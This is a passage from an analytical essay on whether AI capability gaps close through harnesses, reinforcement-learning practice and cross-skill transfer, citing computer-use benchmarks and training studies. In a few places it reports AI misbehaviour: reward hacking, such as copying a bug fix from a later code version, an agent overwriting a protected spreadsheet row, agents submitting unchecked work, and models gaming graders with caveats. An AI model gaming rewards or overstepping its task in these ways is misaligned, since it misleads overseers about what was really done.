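The comparison also doesn't show that a good harness can make a weak model perform well. Sol got only 38.3% on the public games with much the same two settings, below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester. Compaction here only has to preserve what matters for one game with fixed rules. Summarising a month of work is much harder, because it isn't obvious in advance which details will matter.

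### Computer use

One of the five limitations Aschenbrenner listed in 2024 was that models couldn't use a computer. Giving them access is simple. The harness takes a screenshot, the model responds with a place to click or text to type, and the harness carries this out and adds the next screenshot to the context window. Models now do this well on short tasks. The desktop tasks in the original OSWorld benchmark typically take a person about two minutes. On the corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, the best score was 90.2% in August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

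Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, then built a much longer test, described in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours each. The researchers host 31 websites themselves, including imitations of email, banking and team chat, so that they can control what happens during a task. In one task, the model has to file an expense claim. It reads a guide to the rules, finds the amounts in receipts and bank records, and looks up the employee's details in an old report. An email that arrives partway through changes what the claim should contain.

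Each task is graded on an average of 27 points and counts as fully completed only if every point is right. At launch in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the partial credit but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models in that comparison completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. GPT-5.5's completion rate was about the same with 150 steps as with 500.

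Yuan and colleagues found that the models lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted results without checking them. Clicking and typing were rarely the problem. The models spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Some failures came from how the models see the screen. In a hotel-booking task, a pop-up advertisement kept moving, so the model clicked where the close button had been in the screenshot and missed it. Partly for such reasons, only 11% of the tasks that take people under half an hour were also easy for the models, and 44% were hard.

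GPT-5.5 often avoided the screen. Code, direct file edits and similar operations made up 78% of its effort. This looks like a capability contortion, in which the model used its strength in programming to get around its difficulty with visible interfaces. The approach sometimes worked, but in a purchasing task GPT-5.5 directly edited the file behind a spreadsheet and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it.

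Some of the recorded failures may be benchmark errors. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five older computer-use benchmarks had marked as failures, and found that 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong. In some cases the checker had rejected correct work, and in others the task was impossible, such as reporting the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. Among the 122 genuine failures, poor planning and poor checking by the agents outnumbered mistakes such as clicking in the wrong place, as Yuan and colleagues also found. OSWorld 2.0 was not among the five, and its makers tested it for both kinds of error. But even if 15.3% of Opus 4.8's failures on OSWorld 2.0 had really been successes, it would have completed only about a third of the tasks.

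If models fail because they lose track of the task and don't check their work, a developer can try adding software to track the task and check the work. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits the work among three copies of a model. A manager keeps a written record of the task's requirements and hands out one piece at a time. An executor does that piece with a fresh context window. An auditor, which can look at the computer but not change anything, then checks what was actually done, and the manager marks an item complete only if the auditor found evidence for it.

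Their cleanest comparison is on WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine the screen with the command line. With Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus and the same underlying software, the new harness raised the success rate from 51.8% to 80.7%. On OSWorld 2.0, full completion with Qwen rose from 2.8% to 8.3%, or from three tasks to nine. The 2.8% is the benchmark's official result from a different setup, so the division of labour may not explain the whole increase. For Claude Opus 4.7, completion on a subset of 34 tasks rose from 20.0% to 34.3%. These are large gains for a change that doesn't alter the model's weights, but most of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks remained unfinished.

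Newer models have also improved on the 20.6%, though by how much is uncertain. Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's partners, lists both 44.3% and 31.4% for Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. Anthropic's figure for the model, as reproduced by the software company Vellum, is 39.6%. Steel.dev, which tracks these results, warns that the June and August versions of the benchmark differ in their tasks and grading, and that Anthropic changed both for the run in which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 41.7%. Even the lowest of these scores is about one and a half times the launch score, and no new kind of AI was needed to reach it.

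So access alone did not close this gap, and premise 2 is wrong about computer use if it means that the missing item is a mouse and keyboard. The premise is more plausible if the missing items include a way to keep track of a long task and check the results. Ma and colleagues showed that part of this can be added from outside the model, but nobody has yet shown that all of it can.

### The bitter lesson

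Building such parts by hand faces an old objection. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers repeatedly made the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and general methods that could use ever more computing power overtook those programs. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The programs that beat the world chess champion relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.

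ChatGPT's voice mode fits this pattern. At first, one model turned speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. The transcript left out the user's tone of voice, so the language model never received it. In 2024 OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a single model trained on text, images and sound, which could take in speech directly. That would have made much of any earlier work on connecting the three models obsolete. The manager and auditor components may also become obsolete once models learn to keep track of long tasks and check their own work.

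A defender of the iteration argument can accept all of this, because the argument only requires that gaps close, whether through a hand-built part or general learning. A gap is still closed if learning makes the component unnecessary. ChatGPT could hold a spoken conversation using the three-part system, and could do it better using the single model.

I think this reply is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't cover two cases.

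A hand-built part may raise performance for a while and then stop helping, as Sutton says usually happens, and general learning may not be ready to replace it. The partial gains on OSWorld 2.0 could stall in this way. Other gaps may remain despite both hand-built parts and general learning, and past successes with either method are only weak evidence that these gaps will close.

Sutton's lesson applies to hand-built parts mainly where people understand the problem only roughly, as with speech or common sense. Nobody expects a neural network to replace the multiplication circuit in a processor, because people understand multiplication completely and the circuit is already exact, fast and cheap.

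Models have also begun to build their own tools. In a separate ARC-AGI-3 test, ARC Prize ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict where the patrols would go, and check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize cautions that its human testers had no code interpreter, so the results reflect the model and its tools together. Still, no engineer had to foresee that this game would need a patrol predictor. If models can do this reliably outside games, closing many narrow gaps would take far less human labour than it does when developers build every tool.

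## Gaps closed by training data and practice

When no tool will do the job, developers can train the model to do it. Suppose a model keeps filing expense claims incorrectly. The developer builds a copy of the expense software, writes several hundred claims for the model to file, and adds a program that checks each finished claim. The model practises, and training adjusts its weights. The developer then tests it on claims it hasn't seen, looks at what it still gets wrong, and builds more tasks.

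Premises 2 and 3 describe this cycle for gaps caused by missing training data. The cycle works only if the model already succeeds sometimes and someone can tell when it has.

### How a model learns from its own attempts

Much of the published work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses some version of group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times, and its attempts differ because it picks tokens partly at random. A checker gives each attempt a reward, here 1 for success and 0 for failure. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

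advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and the tokens in the failed ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages. Rarer successes get larger advantages. A single success in eight attempts gets +2.65, while seven successes get only +0.38 each.

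The checker tests only the result, so a lucky guess earns as much credit as sound reasoning. *Learning from Failures* (2026) points out that GRPO also penalises all failures in a group equally, even one that was nearly right. The method works anyway because, over thousands of tasks, useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures.

### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight succeed, as *F-GRPO* (2026) notes. Either way, the model learns nothing from the attempts. A model can therefore practise a skill in this way only if it sometimes succeeds already.

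If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, a group of n attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will have at least one success in 8% of groups of eight and 47% of groups of 64. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will have one in less than 1% of groups of 64. Several of the 18 people in the industry whom Barber and Denain interviewed for the research organisation Epoch AI said that a task should have a success rate of at least 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

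*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) explains that even a group with one or two successes gives a noisy signal, because everything the model learns from it depends on those few attempts. Groups with no signal become more common as training goes on, according to *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026), because the model learns to solve the easy problems every time while the hardest stay unsolved. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt fails and the model's performance. This is weak evidence that such failures harm training, because a worse model would fail more problems completely anyway.

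Developers usually get around the problem by including easier tasks of the same kind. One person Barber and Denain interviewed suggested mixing tasks the model never solves with others it solves 5% or 30% of the time. Practice on the easier tasks can help the model start solving the hardest ones occasionally, and it can then learn from those too. Developers might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

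Developers can also train the model on demonstrations from a person or a stronger model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the text of a good attempt, much as it learned to predict internet text in pretraining. It can learn from even one such attempt. Afterwards, it may succeed often enough to learn from practice.

Partial credit helps as well. Suppose an expense claim has four parts, and of eight attempts, two get three parts right and six get only one. With a quarter of a point for each part, the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, so the model learns even though every attempt failed. But it may learn to collect the easy points without completing the claim.

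Other methods are more experimental. *NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary perfect attempt to each group, so if all eight real attempts fail, each gets an advantage of about −0.35. This pushes the model away from what it tried, but not towards any particular alternative. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) lists further options, such as using the known answer to correct failed attempts.

These workarounds leave open whether practice teaches a model anything new or only makes existing abilities more reliable. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen and Gemma models on 48,000 maths problems and compared how many test problems a model solved in one attempt with how many it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. After training, the first number usually rose and the second fell, especially in maths. The models had become more reliable overall but had lost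 some solutions they had found only very rarely before. On BoxNet, a task at which the untrained Qwen model seldom succeeded, both numbers rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% in one attempt and from 34% to 51% in 1,024.

Cheng and colleagues also sorted the Qwen model's solutions by strategy. After training, 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the untrained model used 5% of the time would be absent from all 16 answers 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that a change in how often the model uses its existing strategies could produce both the gains and the losses.

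The source of an ability matters less for premise 3 than it may seem. If a model used to succeed once in a hundred attempts and now succeeds nine times in ten, the gap has closed for practical purposes. The source becomes important when a skill never appears in any attempt, because someone then has to demonstrate it or find a way to break it into easier steps.

### Who builds the tasks, and what they cost

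Barber and Denain cite a news report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Specialised startups build many of these environments, as do developers' own staff and companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which used to sell mainly data labelled by people. Scale AI, another data company, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis, before Meta absorbed most of it. A Scale AI manager said in February 2026 that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, compared with probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

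The prices below come from Barber and Denain, except the last, which is an estimate from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025).

| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| One task with its checker | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | $20,000, but rarely |
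| Computing power for one task over its useful life | $2,400 |

Erdil and colleagues assume that a model attempts a long task 64 times in a training run, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens. The computing power for that task then costs $480 per run, and they assume that the developer uses each task in five runs. They conclude that saving money on tasks makes little sense when the computing power costs so much more. They sell training environments, so they benefit if developers agree. A post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that one hard programming task costs $10 to $1,000, although a reader thought this was 10 to 100 times too low.

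Data vendors can sell the same product to more than one developer. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, from November 2026, estimates that American companies sell roughly half a billion dollars of data to Chinese developers, including some environments. A developer that wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much.

Even so, a billion dollars buys few tasks per skill if every skill needs its own. At $200 to $2,000 each, it buys between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, or about 36 to 360 for each of the 14,000 skills in the European database, not counting the cost of the environments. Cheng and colleagues used 48,000 problems for maths alone. Either training on one skill has to improve others, or developers will have to leave most of the skills out. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also asked why developers would train so many skills in advance if models were about to learn on the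 job.

Both money and quality control limit the number of training tasks. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that it was hard to add tasks without lowering their quality, because someone has to manage the experts and check their work. They worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model that is supposed to fix a bug may find the fix in a later version of the code. One researcher complained that many website copies were too buggy to be useful.

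### How far more practice goes

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured what happens when a model practises for longer. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of chip that trains these models), mostly on maths problems. The share of unseen problems that the model solved followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ).

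Here R₀ is the share solved at the start, C is the computing power used, and A is the ceiling that performance approaches. C_mid is the computing power needed to achieve half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points.

Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and it predicted the second half closely. Their best method had a ceiling of 61%, so on this curve no amount of further practice would have brought the model to 100%. But a more precise calculation in the model's final layer had raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and a larger model had a higher ceiling. This supports the iteration argument, in which developers keep changing the method and the model, but it suggests that more computing power alone won't close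 the remaining gaps.

Results from 2026 suggest that some effects of training are predictable. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size and training settings follow a regular pattern as available computing power changes. Cheng and colleagues found that fitted curves predicted later performance better for some training mixtures and tests than for others.

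In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an October 2025 essay, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning is very inefficient. He compared two graphs that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the model think 100 times as long raised its score on a maths competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, the rise from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. The curve for o3, a later model, fits this estimate, rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

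Ord then estimated that matching a jump such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. Early gains had required little extra computing power because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing power as pretraining, ten times as much raises the total for training by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, as they appeared to be for Grok 4 in a graph from xAI, ten times as much makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord thought that developers could make perhaps one more tenfold increase before further gains required much more total computing power.

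Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord had little data. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and he had to read the slopes from a few points. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning when it was such a small part of the cost. Epoch AI points out that the method of Khatri and colleagues improved more than twice as steeply as ordinary GRPO, though on a much smaller scale than o3. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases required, so Ord's factor of 10,000 becomes 100, and his factor of a million becomes 1,000.

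Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models think for longer, which developers must pay for each time someone uses the model. In its reply, Epoch AI mostly agrees but estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost.

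Developers rarely publish how much reinforcement learning they use, so it is hard to tell who was right. ChinaTalk attributes the improvements from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 entirely to training after pretraining. If so, practice was still producing gains in 2026, but those gains could have come from better tasks and methods as well as more computing power.

Ord's estimate also concerns raising the score on one kind of problem, whereas the iteration argument is largely about adding new kinds. A model that has hardly practised a skill may still improve quickly with more training. His estimate is a stronger objection when developers have already trained a skill heavily and want to improve it far beyond human level.

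### Work that is hard to practise

Toner expects AI to stay jagged, and her reasons point to four places where this cycle can break down. The most obvious is that some results are hard to verify. A business strategy may take years to succeed or fail. Her more everyday example is a parent planning the summer for two or three children, with camps of different lengths, reviews to read, and friends who are going to some camps but not others. Most parents can do this, but it would be hard to write a program that scores the plan. Programming has the same problem on a smaller scale. Barber and Denain quote a researcher who says that many solutions may pass the tests, though some are better designed than others.

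Some work depends on context that nobody can put into text. A developer can copy a code base into a training environment because it is already text, but the Georgetown grants manager's knowledge of whom to ask for an exception is much harder to copy. Toner suspects that a developer who built a model for Georgetown's system would have to start again for the next organisation.

Adversaries create a different difficulty. A scientist who uses AI in her own research has nobody trying to mislead it, but an agent on the open web may encounter prompt injections, instructions that an attacker has hidden in a page or message. Developers can build tasks with known attacks and check whether the model resists them. But attackers then look for new ones, so the attacks the model faces keep changing from those it practised on.

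Physical work is slow and expensive to practise. Some materials research suits existing robots, which can mix compounds and measure their properties automatically. But Toner's husband, a chemist, does research that involves building a part, finding it doesn't quite work, and building another. A developer can't easily run 64 attempts at that, and a simulation would have to include whatever made the first part fail.

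Toner thinks AI is probably improving in many of these areas. Her claim is about which abilities arrive first and how long the others take. It implies that the progress described in premise 3 will be slower and more uneven than the commenter suggested, but it doesn't show that any of these gaps is a hard roadblock.

### Two research projects

A program can check some parts of AI research, such as whether code runs, but it can't easily check whether an answer to a research question is convincing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models take on and the other about detecting when a model's data have changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented chips for experiments and access to the web. Researchers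 who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken software on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix practical problems such as a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a clearer rewrite. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their coauthors beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

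But the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the researchers' own early ideas, but abandoned them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and wrote a paper arguing that this type of detector offered no advantage. One grader called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

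This is roughly what we would expect if training works best where a checker exists, but part of the result doesn't fit. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which any program could check, and the agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore. These failures look more like the cases in OSWorld 2.0 where agents lost track of instructions during long computer tasks, and developers could build practice tasks for them without knowing how to score good research.

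Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Several of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and Toner is a coauthor. To check whether the harness had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on changed data with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. The new agent failed in similar ways, although it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited that model's ability to do advanced AI research.

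Later models may do better, but they still fall short on ordinary professional work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes a November 2026 test in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, did tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

### Graders with written criteria

The main reply to the problem of verification is that work can be checked even when it has no single right answer. An expert can write criteria for good work, and a language model can score each attempt against them. According to ChinaTalk, data companies do this for slide presentations. They may hire management consultants and designers to write the criteria, and the model practises in a copy of PowerPoint until its slides improve. ChinaTalk gives no scores from before and after such training, but developers pay for these products, which suggests that they find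 them useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a precedent. No program can fully check whether an answer is helpful, but training on people's judgements still helped turn language models into useful assistants.

The study by Kirgis and colleagues offers some evidence on whether AI can grade research. The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that was given only the finished paper and the conference's review form. These reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human graders, and the copy never accepted a draft. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could lead to rapid progress through reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The AI reviewers also listed the fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and one outside reviewing tool recommended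 accepting early drafts.

A grader that can recognise bad work may still be useless for training. If it gives all eight attempts the same "Weak Reject", every advantage is zero, just as when a checking program fails them all. Finer scores can make training worse by rewarding chance differences. If seven equally bad papers get 3.0 and the eighth gets 3.1 by chance, GRPO divides by the tiny standard deviation and gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would give one success among seven failures. Khatri and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch of tasks.

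Long attempts are expensive to repeat, too. At $3,000 each, 64 attempts at one research question would cost up to $192,000, compared with $480 for a task in Erdil and colleagues' estimate. If costs keep falling five- to tenfold a year, this will soon be affordable for at least some questions. Making the grader accurate is harder. When the AI reviewers criticised the agents' papers, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing better experiments. If caveats raise the score, a model trained on those scores will learn to write more of them.

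## Whether training on one skill improves others

Developers can't afford a separate training project for each of 14,000 skills, so Premise 3 depends on how much training on one skill improves others.

The main disagreement in the Hacker News thread was over whether training on one skill improves others. The sceptic thought the big companies were spending huge budgets to "improve benchmarks one by one", whereas a general intelligence ought to get better at poker without a poker project. The commenter conceded that a humanlike system would take longer to build if every task needed entirely separate training, but believed that practice at coding also greatly improved other skills, such as long verbal reasoning that involved no code.

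Even a little transfer would help a lot. Suppose that training one skill closes its own gap and also a fraction t of whatever gap remains in every other skill. After k projects, an untrained skill still has

(1 − t)ᵏ

of its original gap. Getting this down to 5% takes about 3/t projects, however long the list is. If t is 1%, 300 projects would do for all 14,000 skills. If t is 0.01%, the formula gives 30,000, and developers might as well train every skill directly. Real transfer differs from one pair of skills to the next and can be negative, so t is at best an average.

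### Fixing one failure at a time

François Chollet argued in August 2024, in effect, that t is close to zero. In one of his examples, ChatGPT said for some months after its release that ten kilos of steel weighed the same as one kilo of feathers, because the internet is full of the version of the question with equal weights. Developers fixed that question, but Chollet said that rephrasing such a question could bring the failure back. Models could also decode a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but only for the few shifts common in online examples. He guessed that 10,000 to 30,000 people worked full time on writing training data, and he called the process whack-a-mole that would never lead to generality.

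Chollet's best evidence, the top language model's score of 21% on ARC-AGI-1, is now out of date. Models have since scored above 90% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, and he has acknowledged OpenAI's o3, which did well on the original test, as a significant breakthrough. Developers can't have achieved these results by correcting individual questions, because every puzzle in the tests is new.

AI companies may still be correcting one type of task at a time, as Claude Opus 5's uneven results on Ning's unfamiliar puzzles suggested. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) defends this version of the objection. It cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, which describes an engineer spending about a week on an environment to fix a single failure of a leading model. Reed says he has seen no compelling evidence that reinforcement learning generalises, and that AI companies would surely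 have shown it by now if they had it. Academic researchers have published some evidence of generalisation, but only for much smaller models.

### Maths practice and other tasks

The cleanest experiment is to train a model on one subject and test it on others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, using only maths problems. One copy was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another learned to imitate worked solutions that a larger model had written for the same problems.

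| Test | Before training | After worked examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Doctoral-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
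| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting made-up answers (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised scores on all eight tests that were not part of the training. Training on worked examples raised two of those scores and lowered six, although it improved the maths score almost as much as reinforcement learning did. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast among more than 20 published models. In most of those models, gains in maths had not carried over to other subjects.

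The likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, which leaves most of its behaviour unchanged. Imitation trains the model to match another model's wording at every token, including those unrelated to maths. When Huan and colleagues compared token probabilities before and after training, imitation had changed them far more than reinforcement learning had, even on tasks unrelated to maths. After reinforcement learning, the words whose probabilities changed most in maths answers were those that connect steps of an argument, such as "But" and "So".

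Some of these gains are smaller than they look. The starting model had not learned to answer questions in a fixed format, so it could lose marks when the scoring program didn't recognise its answer. This would help explain why both kinds of training raised planning scores from 10.7 to more than 65. It may also explain the score of 2.3 on HaluEval, since a model that had only become worse at spotting made-up answers would still get some right by guessing.

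*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to theorems and tested it on MATH-500, a set of ordinary maths problems. The model scored 13% before any training, 55% after training on worked examples, and 65% after reinforcement learning. The first score was low largely because the model ignored the required answer format, which the worked examples taught it, so the ten-point gain from reinforcement learning is better evidence that practice with counterexamples improved its ordinary maths.

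### Does coding help?

The commenter's example was coding, where the results are mixed. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems with GRPO. The version already trained to follow instructions improved from 69.0 to 72.0 on MATH-500 and from 10.1 to 17.6 on puzzles about who is lying. The base version fell from 56.4 to 50.8 on MATH-500 and from 17.9 to 13.9 on the same puzzles, but rose from 0.3 to 31.2 on another kind of logic puzzle. Li and colleagues found that the base model had picked up the rigid format of the code data and often gave answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read.

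Maths practice had equally uneven effects on programming. It lowered the raw model's programming average from 67.5 to 60.6, but the score on one of the two tests in that average rose by 12 points and the score on the other fell by 26. A real change in programming skill should have moved both scores in the same direction. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) started from a stronger model that had already been trained on worked examples. Like Huan and colleagues, it found that practice on maths alone clearly improved programming.

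The evidence is mixed on whether code also helps in pretraining. Earlier studies found that adding it to the text improved general reasoning, and one recommended making it about a quarter of the total. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, repeated the test with a stricter definition of code. They pretrained models from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens, with and without standalone programs, replacing the removed programs with more of all the other data. The models trained with the programs were better at programming but scored 14.38% lower on maths. Maths data improved competitive programming scores by up to 37.11% but lowered scores on reasoning about code by up to 17.30%.

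These figures don't show that code damages mathematical ability. The total amount of text was fixed, so every program replaced other text that might have helped more. Both versions also included pages that mix code with explanation, which Zhao and colleagues think account for much of the benefit in the earlier studies. A tutorial that explains why a program works may teach reasoning that the program alone doesn't.

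### Skills that gain little from other training

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, gave Qwen2.5 models 3,000 practice problems from one of six subjects and tested them on all six. Scores in maths, programming and science rose whichever subject the model had practised. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output rose little unless the model had practised that subject. Maths-trained models from two other groups scored 1% or less on zebra puzzles, where the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues. A model of the same size that had practised all six subjects scored 39.4%.

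Some studies have found more transfer between logic and other skills. Li and colleagues found that practising maths raised their raw model's average puzzle score from 9.1 to 24.1. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), practising logic improved results on a group of cognition tasks by 13.3% and on graph problems by 9.1%. But *When Domains Interact* (2026) also found that logic and puzzles gained little from training on other subjects.

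Cheng, Hao and colleagues suspect that pretraining explains the difference. The internet contains a great deal of maths, code and science, so the model already has knowledge that almost any kind of practice can teach it to use. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) fits this explanation. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the answers, improved maths and code nearly as much as practising maths did, though chat requests can hardly have taught the model much maths. Training with rewards from a program that checks answers, however, soon stopped improving open-ended writing.

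If this is right, transfer is weakest where the iteration argument depends on it most. Premise 2 attributes many gaps to missing training data, and there the model has little knowledge for practice on other skills to bring out. Reed points out that most work lacks this data. The internet is full of writing about how to close a funding round or negotiate, but has few records of someone doing it step by step. Code is unusual because the text of a program is the work itself.

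Agents show the same weakness. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models in one of five text-based environments and tested them in all five. The table gives the gains for Qwen2.5-7B in percentage points.

| Training environment | Gain there | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| Questions with a search engine | +14.9 | +5.9 |
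| Crafting game | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| Household chores | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| Grid world | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Practice carried over very well within an environment. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised the model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. In other environments, the average gain was about 8% of the gain from training in them directly, and about 7% for a smaller model. If gains from different environments built up as in the formula above, training in 35 to 45 environments would nearly close the gap in others of this kind, but nobody has shown that gains build up this way. The effects also varied widely. Practice with the search engine raised the shopping score by 18 points but lowered the score on chores by 10.

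New training can also undo old training, which matters for an argument that relies on repetition. In *When Domains Interact*, a model that practised science and then maths scored 25.4% on science, compared with 38.3% for one that practised only science. A model that practised them in the opposite order scored 40.8%. Xi and colleagues, however, saw very little forgetting when they trained agents in one environment after another. Mixing the subjects seems safer, since Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that a model trained on all six subjects at once usually did as well on each as a model trained on that subject alone.

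Developers can choose tasks that transfer better. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents did better in unfamiliar environments if they had trained in environments that gave detailed observations and required complicated planning. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) estimated during training how much each subject was helping the others and used the estimates to adjust the mixture. This raised the average score on 14 benchmarks by a modest 1.6 to 2.8 points and took very little extra computing time.

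All of these reinforcement learning results come from small models, most with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. Transfer could be much stronger in the largest models, which start with more knowledge, but their developers have not published comparable experiments.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

Believers in transfer can also point out that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

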